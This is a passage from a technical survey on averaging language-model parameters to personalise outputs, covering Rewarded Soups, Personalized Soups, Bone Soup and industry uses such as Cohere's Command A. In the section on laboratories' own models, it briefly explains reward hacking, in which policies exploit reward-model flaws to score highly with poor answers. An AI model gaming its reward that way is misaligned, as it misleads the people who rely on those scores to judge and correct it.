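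$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \frac{E(\theta_1) + E(\theta_2)}{2}$$

Here $E$ is the error rate. They count two networks as connected if the barrier is below 2%.

Their experiments trained two copies of an image classifier from the same random starting point, showing each copy the training images in a different order. For all but the smallest network, parameters between those of the two copies gave error as high as random guessing. The researchers then trained a single network for a while before copying it. With ResNet-20, a small classifier, this rise in error disappeared if the split came after 3% of training. With the larger ResNet-50, which learned a harder task, the split had to come after about 20%. A shared random starting point is therefore not enough by itself, and the network also needs some training before the runs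 separate.

Fine-tuning usually meets this condition, since it starts from an extensively trained model. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained parameters end up close together in the same basin, a connected region of low error, while models trained from random starting points end up further apart and in different basins.

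Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, used this finding to improve image classifiers. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep only the best version. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the versions instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, 72 times and tested the results on ImageNet, a standard benchmark:

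| Model | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.38% |
| Average of all 72 versions | 79.97% |
| "Greedy soup" | 81.03% |
| Combined predictions of all versions | 81.19% |

The greedy soup adds versions one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out images doesn't fall. This leaves out versions that have moved to another basin, which can happen when the learning rate is high. The greedy soup's accuracy was close to that of combining the versions' predictions, which requires running every version on each image.

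Rewarded Soups takes its name from model soups, but averaging is harder in its case because each model is trained for a different goal rather than the same one, which may move their parameters in different directions. The two methods also have different uses. When Rame and colleagues averaged models trained on the same reward, the result was more stable but covered only a small part of the range of trade-offs.

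### Two working hypotheses

Rewarded Soups depends on two claims that Rame and colleagues call working hypotheses, because they support them mainly by experiment. The connectivity hypothesis is that, for every reward $R_k$ and every set of coefficients,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

where $R_k(\theta)$ is the average reward of the model with parameters $\theta$. If the completeness model scores 9 for completeness and the brevity model scores 3, their equal average has to score at least 6, and the same must hold for brevity.

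The right-hand side is the average score a developer would get by picking one of the single-objective models at random for each prompt, as when a coin toss gave the pharmacist either a treatise or a single word. Matching that score is a fairly undemanding standard, but an averaged model may also give a balanced answer every time.

The Pareto-optimality hypothesis is much stronger. It says that the set of averaged models,

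$$\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\},$$

is a *Pareto coverage set*. This means that for every combination of scores on the Pareto front, some averaged model achieves it. The front here consists of the best trade-offs that any model could reach with the same starting point and training procedure.

If this hypothesis holds, some averaged model is optimal for any user whose reward is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i R_i$. A model that maximises the user's reward must be on the Pareto front, because a model that dominated it would score higher. By the hypothesis, some averaged model has the same scores, so it is also optimal. The argument also works for non-linear preferences over average scores, as long as the user's satisfaction rises whenever any score rises.

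The result says that suitable coefficients exist but doesn't say what they are. In particular, they need not equal the user's preference weights.

### The theory for quadratic rewards

Rame and colleagues can prove more if each reward has a simple shape. Near a smooth peak, most functions look like an upside-down parabola. Suppose each reward peaks at the parameters of its own single-objective model and falls with the squared distance from them:

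$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i \lVert \theta - \theta_i \rVert^2$$

The number $\eta_i$ measures how steeply reward $i$ falls. To find the best parameters for a user with preference weights $w_i$, set the gradient of the combined reward to zero:

$$\sum_i w_i\, \eta_i\, (\hat\theta - \theta_i) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \eta_i\, \theta_i}{\sum_i w_i\, \eta_i}$$

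The optimum is an average of the single-objective models, with coefficients proportional to $w_i \eta_i$, so Rewarded Soups can reach it exactly. If the brevity reward is four times as steep as the completeness reward, a user with equal preference weights should get coefficients of 0.2 for the completeness model and 0.8 for the brevity model. The scale of the rewards therefore still matters, since multiplying a reward by ten makes it ten times as steep. A developer who uses the preference weights directly as coefficients ignores differences in steepness.

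In a real network, some parameters matter more for one reward, such as brevity, than for another, such as completeness. Ideally, each parameter would take its value from the model trained on the reward it affects most. Rewarded Soups can't do this because it applies the same coefficients to every parameter.

For two rewards, Rame and colleagues calculate how much this can cost. They let each parameter have its own steepness for each reward, and define $M$ as the largest ratio between the two for any parameter. If each model beats the other by the same amount $\Delta$ on its own reward, and the user gives one of the rewards weight $w$, then

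$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{w^2(1-w)^2(M-1)^2}{w(1-w)(M-1)^2 + M}\;\Delta$$

The table applies this formula to a user with equal preference weights. Each single-objective model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, so choosing between them at random gives a combined reward of 0.5.

| $M$ | Best averaged model | Upper limit for any model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
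| 10 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Very large | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Averaging is close to optimal when the two rewards depend on the parameters in similar ways. When they don't, there may be a much better model that averaging can't produce. However, the limit is a worst case, and one unusual parameter among billions can make $M$ very large without reducing the reward much.

The theory doesn't cover models that have moved far from each other, where the parabola is a poor approximation. It also assumes that each training run reaches the peak of its reward, but preference training normally includes a KL penalty that prevents this. Finally, it assumes linear mode connectivity, because a quadratic reward has no barriers. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that this connectivity is an empirical finding without a full theoretical guarantee.

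### Summaries and a general assistant

The main language experiments started from LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. Rame and colleagues trained low-rank adapters with PPO to write one-sentence summaries, using one public reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. For comparison, they ran MORLHF with several sets of preference weights.

On news articles, the hypervolume (lower is better here) was 0.367 for Rewarded Soups and 0.340 for MORLHF, so MORLHF was about 8% better. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for Rewarded Soups and 1.186 for MORLHF, so Rewarded Soups was about 1% better. Both methods' fronts had much the same shape, although Rewarded Soups used only two training runs for each front.

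The summaries also changed gradually with the coefficients. For a news story about mobs in Malawi attacking suspected vampires, the completeness model's summary mentioned the killings and the no-go zones declared by the United Nations and the American embassy. The accuracy model's summary said only that vigilante violence had caused panic and death. When the accuracy model's coefficient rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the averaged model's summary lost the no-go zones but kept the attacks on suspected vampires. This single example suggests that averaging can produce intermediate answers instead of alternating between two extremes. To check fluency, the researchers measured how well other language models could predict the summaries, and saw no sign that averaging had damaged them.

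The Rewarded Soups paper found similar results for technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant, although for these tasks it compared the method with only one model trained on an equal mix of the rewards. For the assistant, it also averaged four models, each trained with a different reward model. The average balanced all four rewards, but this is weak evidence about personalisation because the reward models didn't represent four different things that users might want. They all judged whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in their architecture and training.

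The evidence is also limited because the summaries were at most 32 tokens long and the scores came from the same reward models used in training, without human judges. Averaging still worked when the researchers doubled the length of training for news summaries and image captions, even though longer training might have pushed the models too far apart to average.

### Similar and conflicting rewards

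Rame and colleagues also tested the method on images and on a simulated robot. The table compares Rewarded Soups with training directly on a weighted sum of the rewards.

| Task | Rewards | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | BLEU4 and ROUGE | Rewarded Soups |
| Image captions | BLEU1 and ROUGE | Equal (hypervolume of 0.140 for both) |
| Image captions | BLEU1 and METEOR | Direct training |
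| Image generation | Two aesthetic scores | Rewarded Soups |
| Image generation | Two aesthetic scores and a safety score | Direct training |
| Humanoid running | Speed, with and without a penalty for effort | Direct training, slightly |

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR score a caption by comparing it with captions written by people. BLEU4 and ROUGE measure similar qualities, but training on METEOR made the other scores worse. In image generation, the safety score tended to be higher for low-quality images, so it conflicted with both aesthetic scores. Rewarded Soups did best when the rewards were similar and lost its advantage when they conflicted.

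Rewarded Soups offers two explanations. Conflicting rewards may push the models further apart, which weakens connectivity. The rewards may also differ more in how they depend on the parameters, which raises $M$ in the quadratic theory. This matters for personalisation because users need different models most when their objectives conflict. Later counterexamples and a variant called Bone Soup address this weakness directly.

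Training directly on a mix of rewards can also improve Rewarded Soups. In the captioning experiment, adding a third model trained on an equal mix of BLEU1 and ROUGE improved the front, so the original averages were not strictly Pareto-optimal. A developer with the budget for more than one run per reward could therefore train a few models on mixtures and average neighbouring ones.

Averaging models trained on similar rewards sometimes produced better results than the hypotheses require. In image generation, a model trained on one aesthetic score did better on that same score when it was averaged with a model trained on a similar reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging also cancels out some of the random variation between training runs, as it does in model soups. In captioning, the average of five models, each trained on a different metric, improved on the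 starting model on every metric except the one the starting model had already been trained to maximise.

The simplest way to choose the coefficients is to use the preference weights themselves. In the captioning experiments, this came close to the best possible choice, as did testing coefficients on separate data. The rewards were BLEU1 and ROUGE, so the result may not carry over to reward models with very different scales.

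To measure how many training runs Rewarded Soups saves, Rame and colleagues calculated the average combined reward across users whose preference weights were spread evenly between the two rewards. Rewarded Soups always used two runs, and direct training needed considerably more to match its average reward.

Coefficients can also fall outside the range 0 to 1. A negative coefficient moves the combined model away from one of the single-reward models, which lowered the corresponding reward in the captioning experiment. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) applies such extrapolation to code-generating models to control the balance between correctness and efficiency in the programs they write.

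### Parameter averaging in laboratories' own models

AI companies have since adopted parameter averaging, but mostly for purposes other than personalisation. One use is to make the reward more reliable. Policies can exploit flaws in a reward model to get high scores for poor answers, which is called reward hacking. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) makes this harder by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their parameters. These reward models are all meant to measure the same thing, so the method is closer to model soups than to Rewarded Soups.

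Google DeepMind used this technique in Gemma 3, a family of openly released language models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the reinforcement-learning stage used improved versions of WARM and of WARP, a related method that averages policies. The rewards covered helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction-following and multilingual ability, and Google DeepMind also aimed to minimise harmfulness. It combined these objectives into one general model of each size and gave users no coefficients to adjust. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the newer models' post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new reasoning mode, and doesn't discuss averaging.

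The most detailed account of averaging in a commercial model is Cohere's *Command A* (2025). Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, built this 111-billion-parameter model in a way that closely resembles Rewarded Soups:

1. It fine-tuned six expert models from one instruction-following model. They specialised in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual text, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts.
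2. It averaged the six experts' parameters.
3. It trained six new experts from that average, using reinforcement learning or preference training suited to each field, and averaged them again.
4. It gave the result further preference training, partly to repair faults that averaging had introduced and partly to improve its style.

The company chose the coefficients by trial and error. Raising an expert's coefficient usually improved the model in that expert's field, but the resulting losses in other fields were much harder to predict. More complicated merging methods did not significantly improve on a plain weighted average.

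Some experts also "collided", meaning that including one made the model worse in another's field. Cohere detected collisions by leaving out one expert at a time, and found that even small differences in how the experts formatted their answers could cause them. To remedy this, it included a little data from the other fields in each expert's training. It concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than their individual quality. For personalisation, this suggests that a developer can't train single-objective models in complete isolation and expect every combination to work.

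Cohere also found that averaging took little work compared with testing the result. It used about 500 measures to evaluate the final model, which was practical because it was choosing one set of coefficients for all its customers. A service that made a different average for each user could not test each one so thoroughly, and would have to assume that untested coefficients give similar results to nearby tested ones.

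Command A does let businesses choose between a "contextual" safety mode and a stricter one, but they set the mode through instructions placed before the conversation, which leave the model's parameters unchanged.

Plain averaging also loses performance when the models have very different skills. *CoMerge* (2026) compares ways of merging five expert models from different fields. A plain average kept about 91% of the experts' performance overall, but only 72% in the worst field. TIES-Merging, which reduces interference between parameters that the experts changed in opposite directions, kept about 95% overall and 85% in the worst field. Personalisation usually combines models that differ in how they answer rather than in what they can do, and Personalized Soups uses averaging for this purpose.

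## Personalized Soups: one model for each declared preference

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each preference a user might declare, such as a wish for concise answers. For each user, they averaged the parameters of the models that matched the user's choices. They compared this with training a single model on every combination of preferences. GPT-4 rated the averaged models higher, but human judges preferred the single model.

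### Eight kinds of user

The experiment used six preferences, arranged in three opposed pairs:

| Dimension | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Easy enough for a child at elementary school | Suitable only for a PhD student in the field |
| Informativeness | Concise | Very informative, with full background |
| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

A user picks one option from each row, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The nurse might choose expert, concise and friendly answers, and the student easy, informative and friendly ones. Neither can say how much each choice matters. The averaging formula allows unequal coefficients, but a declared preference only determines whether a model is included in the average.

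Because preferences are paired with their opposites, the method never averages two directly opposed models, which is where Rewarded Soups did worst. Users whose preferences conflict most sharply get different averages, but milder conflicts remain within a single user's combination. For example, an answer with full background is hard to keep simple enough for a child.

Few people would choose an unfriendly chatbot. *FaST* (2025) used the same three dimensions for the user preferences in a later dataset, but replaced "unfriendly" with "impersonal". *PersonaVLM* (2026) uses 1,800 test cases from the original data to check whether a model can pick the response that suits a user. This evaluation doesn't test parameter averaging.

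### Training the six models

Jang and colleagues started from Tulu-7B, a version of the language model LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The training had five steps:

1. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from GPT4-Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions. The larger model Tulu-30B wrote two responses to each prompt, with an added instruction that stated one preference.
2. GPT-4 chose the response that better matched that preference. No human labellers took part.
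3. The researchers trained reward models on these choices, and on comparisons with a neutral response and a negative one that went against the preference.
4. They trained a separate copy of Tulu-7B on each preference with PPO and low-rank adapters, in one pass through the prompts.
5. For each user, they averaged the parameters of the three chosen models.

The extra responses in the third step give the reward model a wider range of examples. For each prompt, it learns to score the better positive response above the other, a positive response above the neutral and negative ones, and the neutral response above the negative one. Jang and colleagues found that PPO was less robust when the reward model was trained only on pairs of positive responses. This is plausible, because two responses written to be concise provide little information about how to score a rambling one.

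### Training one model on every combination

The main alternative, Prompted-MORL, is a preference-conditioned model that takes the user's choices as text input. During training, each prompt comes with three preference instructions, one from each pair. The reward model scores the policy's response once for each preference, and the reward is the average of the three scores. PPO trains one policy on all eight combinations. Jang and colleagues got better results from a single reward model that takes the preference as part of its input than from separate reward models, and suggest that scores from separate models are hard to put on a common scale.

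Prompted-MORL can learn how preferences interact, for example how to be funny in two sentences. Each model in Personalized Soups trains on a single preference, so it is never trained on such combinations.

*Personalized Soups* also compared four simpler methods. Two were Tulu-7B without further training and ordinary RLHF based on GPT-4's general preferences. Preference prompting gave Tulu-7B the user's choices as instructions, also without further training. Multi-task training taught one model to imitate the responses that GPT-4 had chosen, one preference at a time.

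### Two judges, two winners

The evaluation used 50 open-ended prompts from the Koala test set. Judges compared two methods' responses on each of the user's three preferences, and each comparison scored 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The response with the higher total won. A response could therefore win by being slightly simpler and shorter, even if its tone was much worse.

GPT-4 judged 400 pairs of responses for each pair of methods, and 24 crowdworkers judged 240. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

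| Method | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | **55.23%** | 55.29% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49% | **58.70%** |
| Multi-task training | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Preference prompting | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Untrained Tulu-7B | 44.04% | 42.36% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |

In the direct comparison with Prompted-MORL, Personalized Soups won 53.04% of the decided cases according to GPT-4 (174 wins and 154 losses) but only 43.79% according to the crowdworkers (67 wins and 86 losses, with 87 ties excluded). If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 48 to 58% and 36 to 52%, so neither result clearly favours one method. The actual uncertainty is larger because the comparisons reuse the same 50 prompts.

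The crowdworkers' evaluation may be more reliable than GPT-4's, because GPT-4 also supplied the training labels. Its evaluation therefore partly measures how well each method learned to match its judgments. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups above Prompted-MORL, since both learned from its labels. The crowdworkers weren't ideal judges either, because they judged responses against preferences the researchers had assigned rather than their own.

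The human results also contain a discrepancy. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the wins and losses in the paper's appendix don't match the percentages in the main table. Average win rates recalculated from the appendix are 57.5% for multi-task training, 57.2% for Prompted-MORL and 54.2% for Personalized Soups, which would put Personalized Soups third. The direct comparison between Personalized Soups and Prompted-MORL is the same in both places.

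Personalized Soups had a win rate above 50% against each of the four simpler methods with both judges, so averaging separately trained models produces some personalisation. But despite GPT-4's ranking, there is no good evidence that it works better than training on the combinations directly. The comparison with the untrained methods is slightly unfair, because the researchers used the 50 evaluation prompts to choose which version of each trained policy to test.

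A later experiment reversed even the GPT-4 result. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations*, trained new models from the same starting model and reward data, and tested them on the same 50 prompts and eight preference combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, a single model trained on all eight combinations beat Personalized Soups in 54.02% of decided cases. For this joint training, they converted each reward into the probability of beating a reference response. This put all three rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, which may have made joint training more effective.

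The two experiments also differ in how much personalisation helped. GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups to the untrained model in 59.86% of cases in the original experiment and 79.10% in the later one. However, the averaged models in the later experiment also had the preferences in their prompts. A gap of a few percentage points in either experiment could easily depend on such details.

*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also found that judges disagreed when it applied the method to Llama-3-8B, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the objectives. On the Personalized Soups prompts, GPT-4 preferred the averaged model to the starting model 81% of the time, but reward models gave the averaged model a lower average score (−0.09 compared with 0.32). The gap was widest on helpfulness, where the averaged model scored −0.72 and the starting model 1.06, although GPT-4 preferred the averaged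 model in 72% of cases.

### General helpfulness and accuracy

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which responses were better in general, without mentioning any user's preferences. Ordinary RLHF came first. Personalized Soups, Prompted-MORL and multi-task training were about as helpful as the untrained model, so they didn't bring the general improvement that RLHF did. Preference prompting did clearly worse.

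Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a judge who doesn't know that the user asked for a childlike or unfriendly answer will probably mark it down.

Some answers from the averaged models contain factual errors. The paper prints 16 of their answers to the question of whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. In the easy, concise and sassy answer, a banana is not a fruit, while in most of the others it is. Another answer contains the invented word "herblmdal". Users who asked for different styles thus got different factual claims. None of the six preferences rewards accuracy, so nothing in the preference training specifically discouraged such mistakes. The examples don't show that averaging caused them, because the paper doesn't print other methods' answers to the same question. A developer could add accuracy as an objective for every user, which would require one more model in each average.

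### Adding two new styles

The 16 answers come from a test of how easily each method can add new preferences. Jang and colleagues added "sassy" and "sarcastic" to the style options, which raised the number of combinations to 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. For Personalized Soups, they trained two new models and left the original six unchanged. For Prompted-MORL, they repeated the training with all 16 combinations.

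Personalized Soups won 59.06% of the decided comparisons, up from 53.04% with eight combinations. But only GPT-4 judged this test, and the crowdworkers had already disagreed with it about the same two methods.

Prompted-MORL may also have had less training on each combination of preferences. If it divided a single pass through the 10,000 prompts evenly among the 16 combinations, it trained on each about 625 times, half as often as before. Each model in Personalized Soups trained on all 10,000 prompts. The larger lead could therefore reflect the amount of training as well as the method.

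### Linear and exponential growth

Jang and colleagues argue that Personalized Soups makes personalisation feasible because its cost grows linearly with the number of preferences, while Prompted-MORL's grows exponentially. They write these rates as $O(n)$ and $O(2^n)$, where $n$ is the total number of preferences. With preferences in opposed pairs, the number of combinations is actually

$$2^{n/2}$$

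The six preferences form three pairs, so choosing one from each pair gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pairs. Ten pairs would need 20 single-preference models and give 1,024 combinations, while 20 pairs would need 40 models and give more than a million.

But Prompted-MORL trains one model regardless of the number of combinations, while Personalized Soups trained six in the first experiment. The amount of training grows exponentially only if the single model must be trained on every combination, and a network that takes preferences as text can generalise from some combinations to others.

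The paper's multi-task baseline is evidence of this. It trained on the six preferences one at a time, so its training also grows linearly, but it was evaluated on three at once. It still beat preference prompting according to both judges. In the appendix's human evaluation counts, it won 93 comparisons with Prompted-MORL and lost 94. Other preference-conditioned models also handle preference weights they weren't trained on, at least when they were trained on similar ones.

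Modularity is a more convincing advantage of Personalized Soups. Different teams can train models separately, and adding or removing a preference doesn't change the models for the other preferences. A developer who adds a preference to a jointly trained model has to train the whole model further and check that it still follows the earlier preferences.

Even with averaging, combinations need to be tested, because separately trained models can interfere with each other, as Cohere's experts did. Jang and colleagues averaged at most three models at a time in their experiments.

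### When users combine more preferences

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, tested how Personalized Soups performs as the number of declared preferences rises from one to three. Their own method, CLIPer, leaves the language model unchanged and uses a small classifier to adjust its next-token probabilities. They used the original six preferences, with prompts from the Koala and UltraFeedback datasets. The table shows CLIPer's win rate averaged over both sets of prompts.

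| Preferences combined | Against Personalized Soups, judged by GPT-4o-mini | Against Personalized Soups, judged by a reward model | Against preference prompting, judged by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41.0% | 75.0% | 52.3% |
| Two | 46.6% | 68.1% | 50.3% |
| Three | 56.5% | 80.3% | 53.7% |

In the first row, which covers a single preference, CLIPer's opponent is the model trained on that preference, with no averaging. GPT-4o-mini favoured that model over CLIPer, but it favoured CLIPer once three models were averaged. CLIPer's results against prompting hardly changed, which suggests that the averaged models got worse rather than that CLIPer got better. The reward model's judgements show no steady trend, but they are less informative because the same reward model was used to select CLIPer's training data.

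Simple dilution may be part of the reason. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters of Tulu-7B and $\theta_k$ for those of each chosen model, an equal average of three models is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} (\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

Averaging three models equally keeps only a third of each model's change, compared with half for two models. Zhou, Luo and colleagues warn that humour can disappear when a developer averages a humorous model with others. They also note that the coefficients stay the same throughout a response, even if humour suits one sentence better than another. Joint training dilutes each preference too, but the policy can learn which responses satisfy all three.

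Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, tested Personalized Soups on newer Gemma 3 models, with 15 to 32 specialised policies. The tasks were following general instructions, writing prompts for an image generator, and coaching people about sleep. Their own method, which combines the policies' outputs, performed better with simulated users not used in training, even after they tuned the coefficients for Personalized Soups.

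The choice of coefficients matters more as the collection of models grows. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated them from each simulated user's 100 choices between pairs of responses, with collections of 16 to 29 models. The resulting models beat an equal average of the whole collection in 91.7% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77.1% on image captions and 64.3% on stories. Personalized Soups averages only the models a user has asked for, so it should lose less by using equal coefficients, but Shen and colleagues didn't test that kind of average.

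Preference prompting is a serious alternative because users can put any preference they can declare into the prompt. In the experiment by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, Personalized Soups beat prompting in only 51.34% of decided cases. Prompting requires no extra training, and it probably works better with current models than with Tulu-7B, which dates from 2023. Training separate models is easier to justify when people can recognise what they like in examples but can't easily describe it.

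## When averaged parameters miss the best trade-off

Averaging parameters can lose reward in two ways. The developer may choose poor coefficients, or the best model for a user may not be an average of the single-objective models. Bone Soup, a variant of Rewarded Soups, tries to reduce both losses by training the models on mixtures of rewards.

### A model with two parameters

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, imagine a model with only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

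$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The first reward peaks at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), so these points are the two single-objective models. For a user who weights the rewards equally, setting the derivatives of the combined reward to zero gives the best parameters:

$$(x-1) + (x-3) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 2, \qquad (y-1) + 4(y+1) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; y = -0.6$$

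If the developer uses the preference weights as coefficients, Rewarded Soups produces the midpoint (2, 0) instead. The developer could also choose the coefficient freely. A coefficient of $t$ on the second model gives the average $(1+2t,\; 1-2t)$ and a combined reward of $-4t^2 - 10(1-t)^2$, which is highest at $t = 5/7 \approx 0.71$.

| Model | Parameters | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
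| First single-objective model | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Second single-objective model | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Equal average | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best average | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Best possible model | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | **−2.6** |

The equal average of the two single-objective models' parameters falls 0.9 short of the best possible model. About 0.64 of this gap comes from using the preference weights as the averaging coefficients. No choice of coefficients can remove the other 0.26, because the best model isn't on the line between the two models in parameter space.

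### Unequal curvature

Both losses arise because the rewards curve differently around their peaks. An error of one unit in $y$ reduces the second reward four times as much as the first, while the same error in $x$ reduces both equally. If the 4 in the formula were a 1, the equal average, (2, 0), would be the best model.

This quadratic example is consistent with the quadratic theory of Rame and colleagues, in which averaging is exactly optimal only if each reward falls equally fast in every direction. The second reward here doesn't. Along the line between the two models, it is 2.5 times as steep as the first, so the theory's adjustment for steepness gives coefficients of 2/7 and 5/7, the best available. Some loss remains, as their limit on the shortfall allows, because the best model takes $x$ from halfway between the two models but $y$ from 80% of the way towards the second, while averaging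 applies the same coefficient to both.

Testing several coefficients would avoid the larger loss, but Xie and colleagues test Rewarded Soups with coefficients equal to the preference weights. Some users may therefore get a worse model than necessary. This matters less for the hypervolume, which depends on the whole set of averaged models and not on which user gets which one.

Two rewards can conflict, with peaks so far apart that improving one badly damages the other, and averaging the parameters will still be optimal if the rewards curve in the same way. A greater distance between the peaks increases the loss from averaging only when the curvatures differ.

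### No general guarantee

Real networks aren't quadratic. Shi and colleagues proved that, for the usual KL penalty and most alternatives to it, there are networks, rewards and preference weights for which no average of the single-objective models' parameters gives the optimal policy.

The proof for the KL penalty uses a network that chooses between three responses. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, $\beta = 1$, and each of three rewards gives one point to a different response. The network has two layers, and a response's score is the product of a number from each layer. In the model trained for a given response, both of that response's numbers are 1, and the other responses score 0. Averaging multiplies both numbers by the model's coefficient, so the scores become $\lambda_1^2$, $\lambda_2^2$ and $\lambda_3^2$.

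A user with preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 needs scores that rise in steps of 1/3. If the lowest score is 0, the coefficients must be the square roots of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which sum to 1.39 rather than the required 1. Raising the lowest score makes the sum larger, so no valid set of coefficients gives the scores this user needs.

The theorem doesn't quantify the reward lost by averaging, which is small in this example. The optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 23.0%, 32.1% and 44.8%. Averaging the parameters with the preference weights as coefficients gives 27.2%, 30.4% and 42.4%. The error comes from multiplying two averaged layers. If training changed only a final linear layer, averaging the parameters would be the same as averaging the models' scores, as multi-objective decoding does.

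### The same behaviour with different parameters

Shi and colleagues also show how to ruin averaging without changing what either model does. In an attention layer, a matrix $Q$ produces a query vector $q$ for each token and a matrix $K$ produces a key vector $k$. The dot product of a query and a key determines how strongly one token influences the processing of another. Reversing the sign of both matrices reverses both vectors, but the dot product stays the same:

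$$(-q)\cdot(-k) = q \cdot k$$

The altered model therefore produces exactly the same text. But if a developer averages it with the original, giving the altered version a coefficient of $\lambda$, every dot product is multiplied by $(1-2\lambda)^2$. When the two coefficients are equal, all the dot products are zero, and the layer can no longer distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones.

The researchers tested this on two versions of T5-large, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. With the models as trained, parameter averaging performed about as well as multi-objective decoding. After they reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, averaging performed noticeably worse than decoding.

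Fine-tuning from a shared start is very unlikely to cause such a reversal, because every number in the two matrices would have to change by twice its own size, and fine-tuning usually makes small changes. Shi and colleagues chose the parameters in the three-response proof by hand, so those didn't come from training either. These constructions show that the models' behaviour alone can't guarantee that averaging will work, but they aren't evidence that it usually fails for models with a common origin. In a test with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as objectives, averaging beat multi-objective decoding at three of ten mixed sets of preference weights.

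Models that share a starting point don't always merge well, however. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) examined versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned with different settings, and found that successful merging often depends on whether fine-tuning changed their parameters in similar directions. Selecting versions by this similarity worked about as well as selecting them by their accuracy on held-out images. Because those versions all had the same goal, their changes may be more similar than those of single-objective models, which have different goals. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that when single-objective models differ greatly, their average can do poorly on every objective.

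### Bone Soup: training on mixtures

Xie and colleagues' Bone Soup still averages one model per objective, but it trains each model on a mixture of all the rewards. The dominant reward in each mixture has weight $\gamma$, and the others split the remaining weight equally. With two objectives and $\gamma = 0.6$, one model trains on $0.6\,r_1 + 0.4\,r_2$ and the other on $0.4\,r_1 + 0.6\,r_2$.

The developer then looks for coefficients that combine these mixtures into the user's own preference weights:

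$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \gamma & 1-\gamma \\ 1-\gamma & \gamma \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Inverting the matrix gives the coefficients. For $n$ objectives, the solution is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{w_i - b}{\gamma - b}, \qquad b = \frac{1-\gamma}{n-1}$$

where $b$ is the weight of each minor reward. Rewarded Soups is the special case $\gamma = 1$, in which the coefficients equal the preference weights. In Bone Soup, a coefficient is negative if the user gives an objective less weight than $b$. For instance, with two objectives and $\gamma = 0.6$, preference weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5.

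In the two-parameter example with $\gamma = 0.6$, the models converge to (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their equal average, (2, −0.58), is almost exactly the best possible model. The best models for different users lie along a curve, and a straight line fits a short stretch of that curve better than it fits the whole.

The drawback is that users with extreme preferences fall outside the range. The table shows how much less combined reward different users get in this example than they would from their best possible model. Rewarded Soups uses the preference weights as the coefficients for averaging parameters.

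| Preference weights | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soup, $\gamma = 0.8$ | Bone Soup, $\gamma = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

A user who cares only about the first reward would do best with the first single-objective model, which Rewarded Soups already has. Bone Soup can reach that model only by extrapolating. A low $\gamma$ therefore helps users who want a balance of rewards but hurts those who care mostly about one.

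### Bone Soup's results

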